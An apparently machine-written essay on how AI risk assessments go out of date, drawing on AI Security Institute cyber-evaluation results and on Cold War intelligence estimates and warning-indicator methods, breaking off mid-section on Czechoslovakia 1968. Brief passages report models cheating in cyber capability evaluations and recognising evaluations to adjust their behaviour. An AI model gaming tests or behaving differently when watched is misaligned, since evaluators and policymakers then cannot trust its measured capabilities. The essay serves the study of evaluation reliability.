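# Keeping AI Risk Judgments Current: Estimates, Warning Indicators and Rapid Revision

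## What makes a risk judgment go out of date

An AI risk judgment is a written statement, usually agreed among several experts, of what AI systems can do and what harm could follow. Governments and companies use these judgments to decide what to prepare for. Experts need weeks or months to write, check and approve one, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. By publication, the judgment may describe models that newer ones have surpassed.

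In an invented example, a government institute studies whether criminals could use AI to break into company networks. Its staff test the six strongest models available against a simulated office network, and on 31 March they stop accepting new evidence. None of the six completes the attack, so the staff write that "no AI model can carry out a network attack without human help." Reviewers and officials comment on drafts through April and May. On 12 May a developer releases a seventh model, which can complete the attack. The institute publishes its report on 16 June with the sentence unchanged.

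### Terms

The institute's report is an *estimate*, a considered written judgment about a situation and its likely course, usually agreed on by several experts or agencies. Its *coverage date*, the cutoff for evidence used in it, is 31 March. The *report lag*, the time between the coverage date and publication, is 77 days, and the sentence was false for the last 35 of them.

Suppose the institute also sends ministers a one-page note every Friday, and the note of 15 May mentions the new model and its developer's test scores. Such notes are *current reporting*, which means short, frequent accounts of recent events with little long-range analysis. A minister who reads both documents in June has a newer fact from the note and an older conclusion from the report, but nobody has yet checked whether the fact changes the conclusion.

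An *indicator* is an observable development, named in advance, that would make a feared outcome more likely. The institute might list "a model completes half the steps of the simulated attack". If a tester sees a model do this in April, the observation is an *indication*. The distinction comes from military warning analysis. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook first written in the early 1970s for US intelligence analysts, defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and an indication as information that the step is under way. The definition used here is wider, because AI developers are not preparing for hostilities, but it keeps Grabo's distinction between what analysts expect and what they have seen.

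A *trigger* is a result or event, chosen in advance, that requires someone to review a judgment. An example that would have applied in May is "If any model completes the whole simulated attack, the lead author must revise the report within ten working days." The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses similar triggers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points, then complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and again before they update their report on it.

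*Warning time* is the time between a usable warning and the danger it concerns. If criminals first use the seventh model in September, a correction in late May gives companies about three months to prepare, and a correction in August gives them a few weeks. For Grabo, a warning does not exist until the analyst has conveyed it to the policymaker and the policymaker knows that it is a warning, so a test score near the bottom of the Friday note would probably not count.

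### Four ways of going out of date

A risk judgment can go out of date because the world changes, because new evidence comes out after the cut-off, because readers apply the judgment to models that its authors never tested, or because the test behind it stops working. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the same sentence can have more than one.

If the developer had released the seventh model in July, the institute's report would have been right on publication day and wrong a few weeks later. More careful drafting could not have prevented this, because the cause would be a change in the world. Staff therefore need to keep watching after publication, using indicators that help them notice a change and triggers that make somebody act on it. Watching only product launches is not enough, because a model can change without a new launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government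 body that tests advanced models, had already reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received access to a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model with the same product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer version solved "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

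In the original example, the release came in May, five weeks before publication, so the evidence existed on 16 June but the institute's own cut-off excluded it. The remedy in this case is a shorter report lag, a coverage date printed on the front page, and a last check for new evidence before release. Short lags are possible even for a document that many agencies must agree on. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave 14 March 2026 as the date of its latest information for that year's Annual Threat Assessment, and ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is dated 18 March, four days later. The 14 March date is an outer limit, so some paragraphs may not have been updated that week.

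Speeding up final approval may help less than expected. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluate language models. Some journal articles appeared after the release of a successor to the newest model they tested. In 80.6% of those with usable submission records, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, so faster review could not have prevented this. Gabashvili notes that a successor's release does not make the original finding wrong. An institute that tests models before their release is better placed than most academics, but it should still measure how long each stage of its own work takes before it shortens the review.

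A risk judgment can also go out of date because it is worded too broadly. If a seventh model completes a network attack, "No AI model can carry out a network attack" becomes false, but "None of the six models we tested by 31 March completed the attack" remains true. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates the age of the model tested from what he calls claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after models, tools or access have changed. A dated result remains evidence about the system tested, but it applies to a shrinking range of systems. Many readers never see the narrower claim. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested, and that only 18.4% of the full-text papers give the date of testing.

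Authors can easily fix this by naming the models, settings and date in the same sentence as the claim, because readers will quote that sentence without the methods section. Iacono also proposes that authors update individual claims rather than whole papers. Under his scheme, rankings and claims that AI can or cannot do something need review after any major new model. Findings about how people trust or use AI often last longer. He offers this as a reporting aid and has not tested it as an expiry schedule, but it would spare an institute from rewriting a whole report each time one claim goes out of date.

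Finally, a risk judgment can go out of date because the tests behind it stop measuring ability accurately. One cause is *saturation*, when the best models complete a test every time and testers can no longer tell which is strongest or whether the next model is stronger still. AISI has come close to this. The longest task in its main set of cyber tests would take a human expert about 12 hours. By May 2026 Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six, so AISI placed some of the latest models at the limit of what the set can measure. Saturation is easy to mistake for a halt in progress because scores stop rising. Scores can also overstate ability when models find ways round a test. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Revising the text more often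 fixes neither problem. Somebody has to build harder tests before the old ones saturate, and check how models earned their scores.

### Stale judgments and wrong ones

The sentence may already have been false when the institute wrote it. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and produces, that a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the best models could complete with an 80% success rate from about two hours of human work to about fourteen. A tester who set the limit at 2.5 million tokens could therefore have written "no model can do this" about a task that a model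 could complete with more tokens.

AISI used the low cap because it keeps scores comparable between old and new models, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time. The cap makes sense for tracking a trend, but results obtained under it are weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

In the invented case, testers can tell the two faults apart by retesting the six models from March with a larger budget and better tools. If one of them now completes the attack, the judgment was wrong when it was made. If all six still fail and only the seventh succeeds, the judgment went out of date. This check requires knowing exactly which versions the first testers used, and authors often leave this out. Of the 40 studies in Iacono's set, which he chose for variety and not as a representative sample, seven gave a precise version.

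Testing weak models has much the same effect as a low budget. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper in their audit tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on a general capability index than the best one publicly available at the time. The gap falls to 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state when the testing took place, so its size is uncertain, but in both cases the tested model trailed the best one available. A conclusion about "AI" drawn from such a model was too broad from the start.

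Wrong judgments need better methods and people whose job is to challenge them. Revising them faster could even do harm by putting a recent date on the same mistake. The standard example is the US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, which analysts finished in less than three weeks. CFR's *National Intelligence Estimates* recounts that a Senate committee later found most of its major judgments either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. Much of the evidence was also old, because American agencies had had no human sources in Iraq collecting on these weapons since UN inspectors left in 1998.

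### The comparison with intelligence, and where it breaks down

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and funds and carries out research into safeguards. Its readers want different things. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national security partners, international counterparts, the public and AI companies, which use the findings when deciding how to deploy a model. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works with AISI, publishes advice to businesses. In November 2026, AISI's directors also wrote to the head of government (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

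A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a question. Officials agree its terms of reference, a lead author drafts it, up to seventeen agencies comment and meet to settle the text, and a board of senior officials approves it. This takes time, and the subject can change before the agencies agree. According to CFR, drafting normally took four to eight weeks before 2002, but the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months and went through a last-minute review when new intelligence arrived. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the same problem as their reason for issuing an early update to the International AI Safety Report. Intelligence agencies have a longer record of failures than AI assessors do, and outsiders have examined many of those failures in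 detail.

The main difference is that an institute with access to a model can set it a task, watch what it does, and repeat the test with more resources each time. An adversary hides his intentions, and nobody could test the Soviet army's ability to invade in this way.

Capabilities can be hard to measure, just as intentions can. Grabo, who worked on the problem for three decades, called it a mystery that the idea that only intentions are hard to measure is so popular. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the offensive of November 1950 were probably at least double most estimates, and in the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. In Vietnam, analysts could often tell days ahead that an offensive was coming, but struggled to work out what the units could do. AI has an advantage because experiments can be repeated, but this depends on conditions that may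 not hold.

Testing a model requires access to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot legally make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. AISI can always test open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. But it found that two leading ones performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the newest closed models can do. Testing also depends on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. Bengio and his co-authors note that some models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so evaluators face a little of the concealment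 that intelligence analysts know well.

Intentions also still matter. Grabo regarded an extraordinary build-up of forces as often the best single sign of intent, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. The same inference does not work for AI, because developers build general capability to sell to customers. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated network does not show whether any criminal plans to try it on a real one, or would succeed against a network that somebody is defending. On those questions an AI safety institute, much like an intelligence agency, has to work from indirect signs.

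## Intelligence estimates that events overtook

US intelligence agencies have written National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) since November 1950, and by 1969 they had completed about 1,500. People mostly remember the few that events contradicted. Such an estimate may have been too old, but it may also have rested on a wrong assumption from the start, lacked evidence that nobody had collected, or come too late because the agencies were slow to agree. Age was the main fault in only one of four well-known cases, which range from Cuba in 1962 to Afghanistan in 2021.

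### How the agencies make an estimate

The fullest account of the process comes from Kent (1994), in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*. Kent was a Yale historian who from 1952 to 1967 chaired the Board, a panel of senior officers and scholars that oversaw every NIE. In his time the steps were these:

1. Someone asked for an estimate. The request could come from the President, a department or the Board itself, and a committee of agency heads decided whether to accept it.
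2. The Board's office wrote terms of reference. These set the subject, scope and period, and listed the questions to answer, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. If time allowed, the agencies also used the list to tell embassies and military attachés what to look for.
3. The State Department and the military services sent in written contributions. These were often long research papers, and only fragments of them reached the finished estimate.
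4. A staff member wrote a draft, and the Board reviewed it.
5. Representatives of the agencies met the Board and went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Anyone who could not accept a judgment could argue for a change or reserve the right to dissent.
6. The agency heads met to approve the text. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and chaired the meeting, was personally responsible for the findings. The others could not outvote him, but they could record their disagreement in footnotes.

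Kent said the whole process took six to eight weeks for an average estimate and six to eight months for the large papers on Soviet forces. The office could produce about one full estimate a week.

The coordination meetings were slow partly because agencies had interests to defend. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force wanted a large bomber force of its own and dissented from the view that the Soviet heavy bomber force would grow only modestly. Kent still thought the meetings were worth the time. He had often seen a representative arrive with a far-fetched argument that collapsed once the others examined the evidence.

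The steps have changed little since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, written in 2011, the National Intelligence Council now runs the process, and the Director of National Intelligence and the agency heads consider the final text. Some insiders doubt that the result is worth the effort. John McLaughlin, who had overseen estimates as the CIA's deputy director, told 9/11 Commission staff that estimates took a long time and that negotiation weakened their judgments. Senior officials who reviewed the intelligence on Iraq in 2004 found that the analysts who drafted an estimate had usually written the earlier papers it drew on, and that much of their work was compiling those papers' conclusions.

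If the drafters mostly compile existing analysis, some of an estimate's conclusions may be older than its coverage date. An estimate approved in October may contain a conclusion that somebody reached in the spring and nobody has checked since.

### Special Estimates and Memoranda to Holders

When the normal process is too slow, the agencies can write a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), called a Special Estimate before 1954. The National Intelligence Council defines an SNIE as an NIE scheduled at short notice, usually on a narrower question.

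However, the label does not reliably show that a paper was written quickly. Kent's office created the series in January 1951 for secrecy. It had written a sensitive paper on holding a beachhead in South Korea, and feared that regular readers would notice a missing number in the ordinary series and telephone to ask for it. Later the office also used the label for other secret subjects, highly technical papers, and papers that would soon be out of date.

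The fastest SNIE that Kent remembered took one evening. On 5 November 1956, with British, French and Israeli forces attacking Egypt, the Soviet premier sent a threatening note to Britain and France. Kent's office received the official translation at about 9 p.m. One officer drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the agency heads discussed it until almost midnight, then approved it. They skipped the terms of reference, written contributions and coordination meetings. Most urgent papers kept more of the process. Staff might replace the written contributions with an afternoon of discussion, but they almost always tried to consult the other agencies before the final meeting. Kent warned that hurried papers were often badly written, because nobody had time to work out where the agencies really disagreed.

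A Memorandum to Holders, also called a Memorandum for Holders, amends an existing estimate and goes to the people who hold copies of it, so the agencies don't have to rewrite the whole document. The National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005) lists it as a separate type of product. In the early 1950s, Kent's office marked updates by adding a suffix to the old number, so NIE 63/1 updated NIE 63.

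A 1962 update on Cuba shows what such an amendment can change, although the agencies issued it as a numbered estimate rather than a memorandum. The original, *National Intelligence Estimate Number 85-62* (1962), is dated 21 March and has a section on Fidel Castro's relations with the Communists. Five days later, Castro went on television to denounce Aníbal Escalante, a veteran Communist who had been filling the new ruling party with his own followers. On 1 August the agencies issued CIA's *The Situation and Prospects in Cuba* (1962), labelled on its cover as a supplement to the March estimate. According to the text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate No. 85–2–62* (1962), they now concluded that Castro had asserted his primacy and that the "old" Communists and the Soviet Union had had to accept it. They also judged that the Soviet Union was becoming ever more deeply committed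 to his regime. The correction was useful, but it came more than four months after Castro's speech.

The agencies also sometimes dealt with ageing by limiting how far ahead an estimate looked. On 30 April 1954 they issued a paper on what would follow in Indochina if the French fortress of Dien Bien Phu fell, which it did a week later. Their next paper in the National Intelligence Council's collection, dated 21 May, covers probable developments "over the next 30 days", a limit stated in the title, so a reader in July would have known not to rely on it.

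### Cuba, 1962

Soviet military deliveries to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962, and US intelligence agencies began work on SNIE 85-3-62, their third estimate on Cuba that year. They approved it on 19 September. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, recalled that the work went faster than usual but was far from a crash job, and that the draft passed through all the normal stages.

The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They considered whether Moscow would send medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach American cities. They judged that the missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but that sending them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean accepting far more risk than Moscow ever had. They thought a submarine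 base was more likely. Twenty-five days later, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

| Date in 1962 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | The agencies detect a Soviet military build-up and read it as defensive |
| 10 August | John McCone, Director of Central Intelligence, tells senior officials that he expects offensive missiles |
| 19 September | The agency heads approve the estimate |
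| After mid-September | A few reports from observers in Cuba begin to describe or suggest offensive weapons |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs the missile sites |

Kent conceded that the Board had reached the wrong conclusion, but he defended how it had reached it. The CIA's Inspector General later searched more than a thousand reports and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought only two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, and none of these had arrived by 19 September. Analysts also had reason to distrust reports from the ground, because aerial photographs had repeatedly shown them to be inaccurate or wrong.

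With no direct evidence, the Board reasoned from precedent. It judged that Soviet leaders would not take such a gamble in Cuba, because they had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about the island. Kent thought the outcome showed that the Board had read the American mood correctly and the Soviet leadership had misjudged it. He did not think any method could reliably predict an opponent's blunder. He also did not want analysts to protect themselves by always reporting the worst case, because readers would either stop listening or become alarmed.

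Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, accepts much of this account but points out that the argument depended on Moscow understanding how angry Americans were about Castro. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested this assumption. The analysts also missed how Khrushchev thought he could avoid the danger. He expected that once the missiles were working, the United States would not dare to attack, even after it discovered them.

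Kent admitted that the Board had never gone on to ask whether the Soviets might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent to an attack on Cuba. Smith notes that Khrushchev did regard the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion of the island. So the agencies seem to have been roughly right about why the Soviet Union was arming Cuba, but wrong to infer that this purpose ruled out nuclear missiles.

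People who examined the case afterwards disagreed about how serious the failure was. In February 1963 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rated the agencies' work before 14 October poorly. Russell Jack Smith, who later headed the CIA's analysts, agreed with Kent that the analysis had not failed. McCone had been right, but one scholarly study cited by Smith found no general lesson in that. One correct forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill without a record of his other forecasts.

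The estimate was wrong mainly because it assumed the Soviets would be cautious, and too little intelligence was collected to correct that assumption. The estimate was not out of date, since it was less than four weeks old when the photographs disproved it and was the third on Cuba in six months. Coordination was not especially slow either. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's essays, records that McCone had to demand new reconnaissance flights over the island after he returned to Washington in September. A rule requiring the Board to reopen the estimate when the first suspicious reports came in might have brought the flights forward by some days. It might also have achieved nothing, since Kent doubted that analysts would have believed the reports.

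### Iran, 1978

During 1978 the US intelligence agencies were drafting a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iran. They had not finished it by the autumn, and they never issued it. Protests against the Shah had begun in January and grew through the year. On 8 September troops fired on a crowd in Tehran, in October strikes spread to the oilfields, and in November the Shah appointed a military government. He left the country on 16 January 1979.

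The shorter papers that came out on time were also wrong, so slow coordination does not fully explain the failure. In a January 1979 review, staff of the House of Representatives' intelligence committee quoted an August 1978 CIA assessment that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation. On 28 September 1978, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it expected the Shah to remain in power for the next ten years. If the agencies had rushed out their estimate that month, it would probably have repeated these views with more authority.

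The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the CIA's internal post-mortem, traced the error to analysts' belief that the Shah would use all the force he needed if the protests seriously threatened him. While he held back, they concluded that he was not in serious danger. The belief was hard to correct because only his failure to act when his rule was already collapsing could clearly disprove it.

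Intelligence collection was also weak. American officials had few contacts with the religious opposition, partly because they did not want to offend the Shah, and the CIA had only a handful of analysts working on the country. The wrong assumption and the weak collection contributed most to the failure. The slow drafting was also a failing, but finishing the draft sooner would not have helped unless somebody had first questioned its assumptions. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the analysts less certain, but he did not claim it would have enabled them to predict the revolution.

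### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The British government asked a committee under Lord Franks to examine what ministers and officials had known beforehand. The committee's *Falkland Islands Review* of January 1983, usually called the Franks report, draws on the secret intelligence assessments of the time.

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees intelligence assessments for British ministers, had last made a full assessment of the Argentine threat in July 1981. It expected Argentina to prefer negotiation as long as it believed Britain was willing to discuss sovereignty. The JIC saw a high risk that Argentina would turn to force if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer. It thought this could happen quickly and without warning, and did not rule out a full-scale invasion.

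This judgment included what eventually happened, but only if a condition was met, and several events over the next nine months bore on that condition. In December 1981 General Leopoldo Galtieri became president at the head of a new junta. Talks in New York in late February 1982 made no progress on sovereignty, and the Argentine government then announced that it might choose another course if the talks continued to fail. Newspapers in Buenos Aires wrote about military action. On 19 March a party of Argentine scrap-metal workers landed without permission on South Georgia, another British island in the region, and raised the Argentine flag. The JIC's staff considered whether to revise the July assessment and decided that it still held.

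The main fault was that the assessment was out of date. Franks and his colleagues found that the assessment machinery had been "too passive" in a fast-changing situation and had given too little weight to the Argentine press and to diplomatic signs. The JIC's July assessment had an indicator, the development that would make an invasion likely, but no trigger, because nobody had a duty to check at fixed times whether that development had begun.

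The committee also concluded that the government could not have foreseen the invasion of 2 April, because the junta decided on it very late. A new assessment in early March could still have given ministers a reason to act on a raised risk, even without a date for the invasion. In November 1977, after a fresh JIC assessment gave them such a reason, ministers secretly sent a nuclear submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic before a round of talks. A submarine takes about two weeks to get there, so a new assessment would have had to come by the middle of March to be of much use.

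### Afghanistan, 2021

Revising estimates more often, as the Falklands case suggests agencies should, is not always enough. In the summer of 2021 US agencies revised their forecasts of how long the Afghan government would last, and it still fell sooner than they expected. Those assessments remain secret, and public accounts of them come mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, so their exact wording and level of confidence are uncertain.

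The Wall Street Journal reported on 23 June 2021 that U.S. intelligence agencies had dropped a more optimistic view and now thought the Afghan government could collapse as soon as six months after American forces left. On 11 August, Reuters reported a new assessment that the Taliban could isolate Kabul within 30 days and possibly take it within 90. The Taliban entered the city on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

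Each reported revision shortened the forecast, but not by enough, probably because the forecasts depended on how long Afghan soldiers would keep fighting. Each surrender gave other units a reason to surrender too, so the collapse accelerated. An analyst who shortens the forecast in line with last month's losses will be late each time under those conditions. The assumption about the soldiers' will to fight seems to have contributed more to the error than the interval between assessments, although confirming this would require the full documents.

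### What post-mortems can show

These cases are famous because they went badly, and nobody sets up an inquiry into an estimate that stayed accurate for years. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) observe in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* that inquiries sometimes follow a surprise with serious consequences, and that their lessons apply first to similar threats and regions.

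This selection makes it hard to learn why estimates fail by studying failures alone. In 1962 the Board trusted Soviet precedent and was wrong, but the same reasoning had presumably served analysts well in earlier crises. Someone who reads only the Cuban inquiry could conclude that precedent is a poor guide, when it may be a good guide that sometimes fails. Kent also named groups of estimates he was proud of, including those on China and a pessimistic series on Vietnam that correctly judged the Communists' staying power. He was judging estimates he was responsible for, but an official inquiry was unlikely to produce a better list.

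Investigators also know the outcome. After 14 October the Inspector General could pick out eight relevant reports because he knew he was looking for missiles. In September the same reports were among many others that, as Kent put it, could support or destroy almost any hypothesis. A fair investigator has to reconstruct everything that was available at the time, including the reports that suggested the wrong conclusion. Investigators can establish when a report arrived, who saw it, and whether anyone reopened the estimate as a result much more firmly than they can establish what staff should have concluded. The finding that the JIC made no full reassessment after July 1981 does not depend on hindsight, but the view that its staff should have sensed the danger partly does.

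Kent's office tried to do better by reviewing estimates whether or not they had proved wrong. From 1956 the agencies required a "validity study" with each new estimate on an old subject, comparing the earlier judgments with what had happened since. The staff covered roughly a hundred estimates in almost three years. They could score forecasts of things like economic growth or the date a weapon would enter service. On political questions, they often could not tell what the old text had meant, or had nothing to compare it with except their own latest estimate. The agencies let the validity studies lapse.

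Vague wording was part of the problem. In 1951 the Board described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Kent asked its members what odds they had in mind, one said 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another said 20 to 80. Nobody can tell whether events have overtaken such a judgment, because the people who made it never agreed on what it meant.

Even precise figures need a rule for what counts as an error. *On the Accuracy*, a 1969 essay by Kent's successor Abbot Smith, gives the example of an estimate that the Soviets will have 500 missiles of a certain type when they turn out to have 510. Most readers would accept that, but it is not obvious how large the error must be before the estimate is wrong. Smith reckoned that the 1,500 NIEs written by then contained at least 25,000 judgments. He thought that a score of 95 per cent would be nothing to boast about, because most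 of the judgments were too easy. A useful score would have to cover only the important judgments, but the officials who read the estimates would not agree on which those were.

Historians can avoid some of these problems by choosing a subject in advance and checking every estimate on it, good or bad. *Cuba's Strategy in Latin America* (2021), published in the CIA's journal, does this for the agencies' judgments of Cuban policy from 1960 onwards, using archives that Latin American countries have opened over the past two decades. Those archives took a long time to open, so an organisation that wants to know sooner how well its judgments last has to make them checkable by recording a date, a probability and what would count as being wrong.

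## How warning analysts build and read lists of indicators

Before the Falklands invasion, British analysts had identified the development that would make an attack likely, but nobody had a duty to keep checking for it. US intelligence agencies had been trying to make such checks routine since the late 1940s. Their analysts listed the steps a hostile state would probably take before attacking, watched for each one, and met regularly to judge what they had seen. Cynthia Grabo wrote her textbook to teach the method. She was also defending her profession, so her description of the method deserves more trust than her judgments about who was right in a particular crisis.

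### Building the list

Before going to war, a state must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and order the attack. Grabo advises analysts to work out the other steps from history and logic, the country's military doctrine, and its behaviour in its most recent real crisis. She rates real behaviour highly because no theory can replace it. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the agencies refined their lists using what they had learned about Soviet call-ups and supply.

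Analysts then turn each step into things that someone could observe. "Mobilisation" is too general to look for, so a list might break it into a dozen entries. For example, an army that expects casualties needs more doctors, blood and medicines, so an analyst can list sudden call-ups of doctors, larger blood-collection programmes and shortages of drugs for civilians. Heavy purchases of anti-malarial drugs might suggest that the troops are going to a region with malaria.

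Lists also include steps that collectors will probably miss, in case they happen to see one. Even in a major crisis, a country may take only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors will see even fewer. Seeing only a few steps is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, but largely gave this up because the same step could come months before an attack or just before it. In 1968 some Soviet units moved to the Czechoslovak border in early May and waited there for more than three months before the invasion. In 1956 the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt.

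Grabo thought that writing the list might be more useful than having it. During the writing, specialists in transport or mobilisation had to explain the details to warning analysts, who often knew only in general what to look for. The people who wrote the list seldom needed to consult it afterwards. Collectors abroad tended to leave it in the safe, since they needed specific instructions about what to look for in their own area.

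The method works best when a single opponent is carrying out a plan. CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid that draws on more than two dozen cases, distinguishes sudden hostile acts from abrupt system failures, such as the collapse of the Shah's government in Iran, and from slow transformations, such as industrial revolutions. Nobody plans a technological revolution from start to finish, so analysts cannot list a planner's necessary steps and have to watch trends and weaknesses instead. Anyone drawing up indicators for AI is closer to this position.

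### Keeping files and judging the pattern

Grabo considered a chronology the most useful tool in warning work. The analyst enters every development, report or rumour that might matter under the date when it happened, with a note on its reliability. Filing by date of receipt would hide connections, because a report of an event in May may not arrive until July. Once the entries are in order, the analyst may see that a change in propaganda coincided with a secret call-up of reservists, which suggests that one decision lay behind both. The chronology should also include actions by the analyst's own side, since the opponent may be reacting to them.

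Old files can suddenly become valuable again. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had responded to the Hungarian revolt, but interest revived in the summer of 1968.

Analysts must then judge what the entries mean together. Grabo says that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning and never will. Some items matter far more than others, and many fit several explanations. She therefore asks analysts to decide whether each item points to war, peace, something in between, or nothing, and to consider how often it happens when no war follows. In peacetime, armies rarely lay mines in the approaches to their ports or send prisoner-interrogation teams to front-line units, so one such report may outweigh many accounts of ordinary troop movements.

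Analysts need to treat a lack of reports with the same care. If collectors have checked the reserve depots and found them full, that is evidence against an attack, but a lack of reports because nobody has checked is not. Grabo warns against writing "we have no evidence that" when there was little chance of getting the evidence.

To judge the whole pattern, she suggests five questions:

1. Is the country's leadership committed to the objective?
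2. Could military force achieve it, at least in part?
3. Does the country have enough force, or is it building enough?
4. Have the alternatives to force run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

An attack is likely if the answer to all five questions is a firm yes, and less likely with each "no." Grabo does not consider the questions foolproof, because leaders sometimes miscalculate or act in desperation.

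The third question is about capability, and the others are mostly about intention. Grabo thought analysts should judge both, but she wanted them to describe the capability first and keep the two judgments separate. In March 1950 US Army intelligence correctly reported that North Korea could attack the South at any time. It added, with little argument, that it did not expect an attack for the time being, but North Korea attacked in June. The judgment about capability was itself a warning, and the second judgment weakened it.

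Analysts also disagreed about how much proof they needed. Order-of-battle analysts, who kept the official record of foreign military units, normally wanted to identify a unit before they accepted that it had moved. This kept the record accurate in peacetime but could delay a warning. In the summer of 1950, many reports described Chinese troops travelling north towards Manchuria, on the Korean border. Grabo estimates that the demand for identified units delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. She wanted supervisors to hear both sides and report an unconfirmed build-up as unconfirmed, instead of letting order-of-battle analysts veto the report.

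### Persuading somebody to act

Grabo describes a warning as a judgment that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late, so the analyst has to persuade someone with the power to act. She advises against putting an ominous phrase deep in a factual report, since a busy official may read only the first paragraph. She also objects to sentences that say a build-up increases the enemy's ability to attack "if he should decide to do so", because they imply that the enemy has made no decision when the build-up itself suggests that he has.

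China's entry into the Korean War shows how a warning can fail after analysts have issued it. On 3 October 1950 China told the Indian ambassador that it would intervene if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. Troops under UN command first met Chinese forces in Korea on about 26 October. On 15 November the committee responsible for judging enemy intentions issued a warning of major intervention that Grabo calls substantial, though less clear than it could have been. General MacArthur's forces kept advancing without preparing defences, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Grabo could not establish who had read or believed the warning. She thought that one staff officer could have changed the outcome by convincing MacArthur in time, whatever Washington concluded.

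### The Watch Committee

The agencies set up the committee within weeks of the North Korean attack, according to Grabo's short 1987 study, *Warning Intelligence*. It soon became the Watch Committee, met every week, and reported to the heads of intelligence and to policy officials. For most of its 25 years it had a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, which drew people from several agencies and worked only on warning.

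Most weeks the committee had little to report. Grabo compares its routine reports to insurance because they gave readers some assurance that somebody had examined the possible signs of danger. One former chairman used to say that going through each possible indication carefully mattered far more than the report's wording and layout.

The committee met regularly but could still be wrong. In the week before that first contact with Chinese forces in Korea, it stated that China was increasingly likely to have decided against open intervention. Its members thought the best moment to intervene had passed, because North Korean resistance was collapsing.

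In 1975 the agencies closed the committee and cut its research staff. Responsibility for warning later passed to a single senior official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the spring of 1968 the Czechoslovak Communist leader, Alexander Dubček, began to relax censorship and political control. The Soviet Union feared losing its hold on the country. Grabo uses the months that followed to show how analysts can collect excellent evidence and still fail to reach a clear judgment.

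American intelligence missed the call-up of reservists for the units that moved to the border in May. It saw much more in July, partly because the Soviet Union announced a series of "exercises" to explain its mobilisation. Soviet authorities took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest and used them to carry supplies forward. At the end of the month, travellers in Poland reported heavy Soviet troop movements, and 11 or 12 Soviet divisions turned out to be there instead of the usual two.

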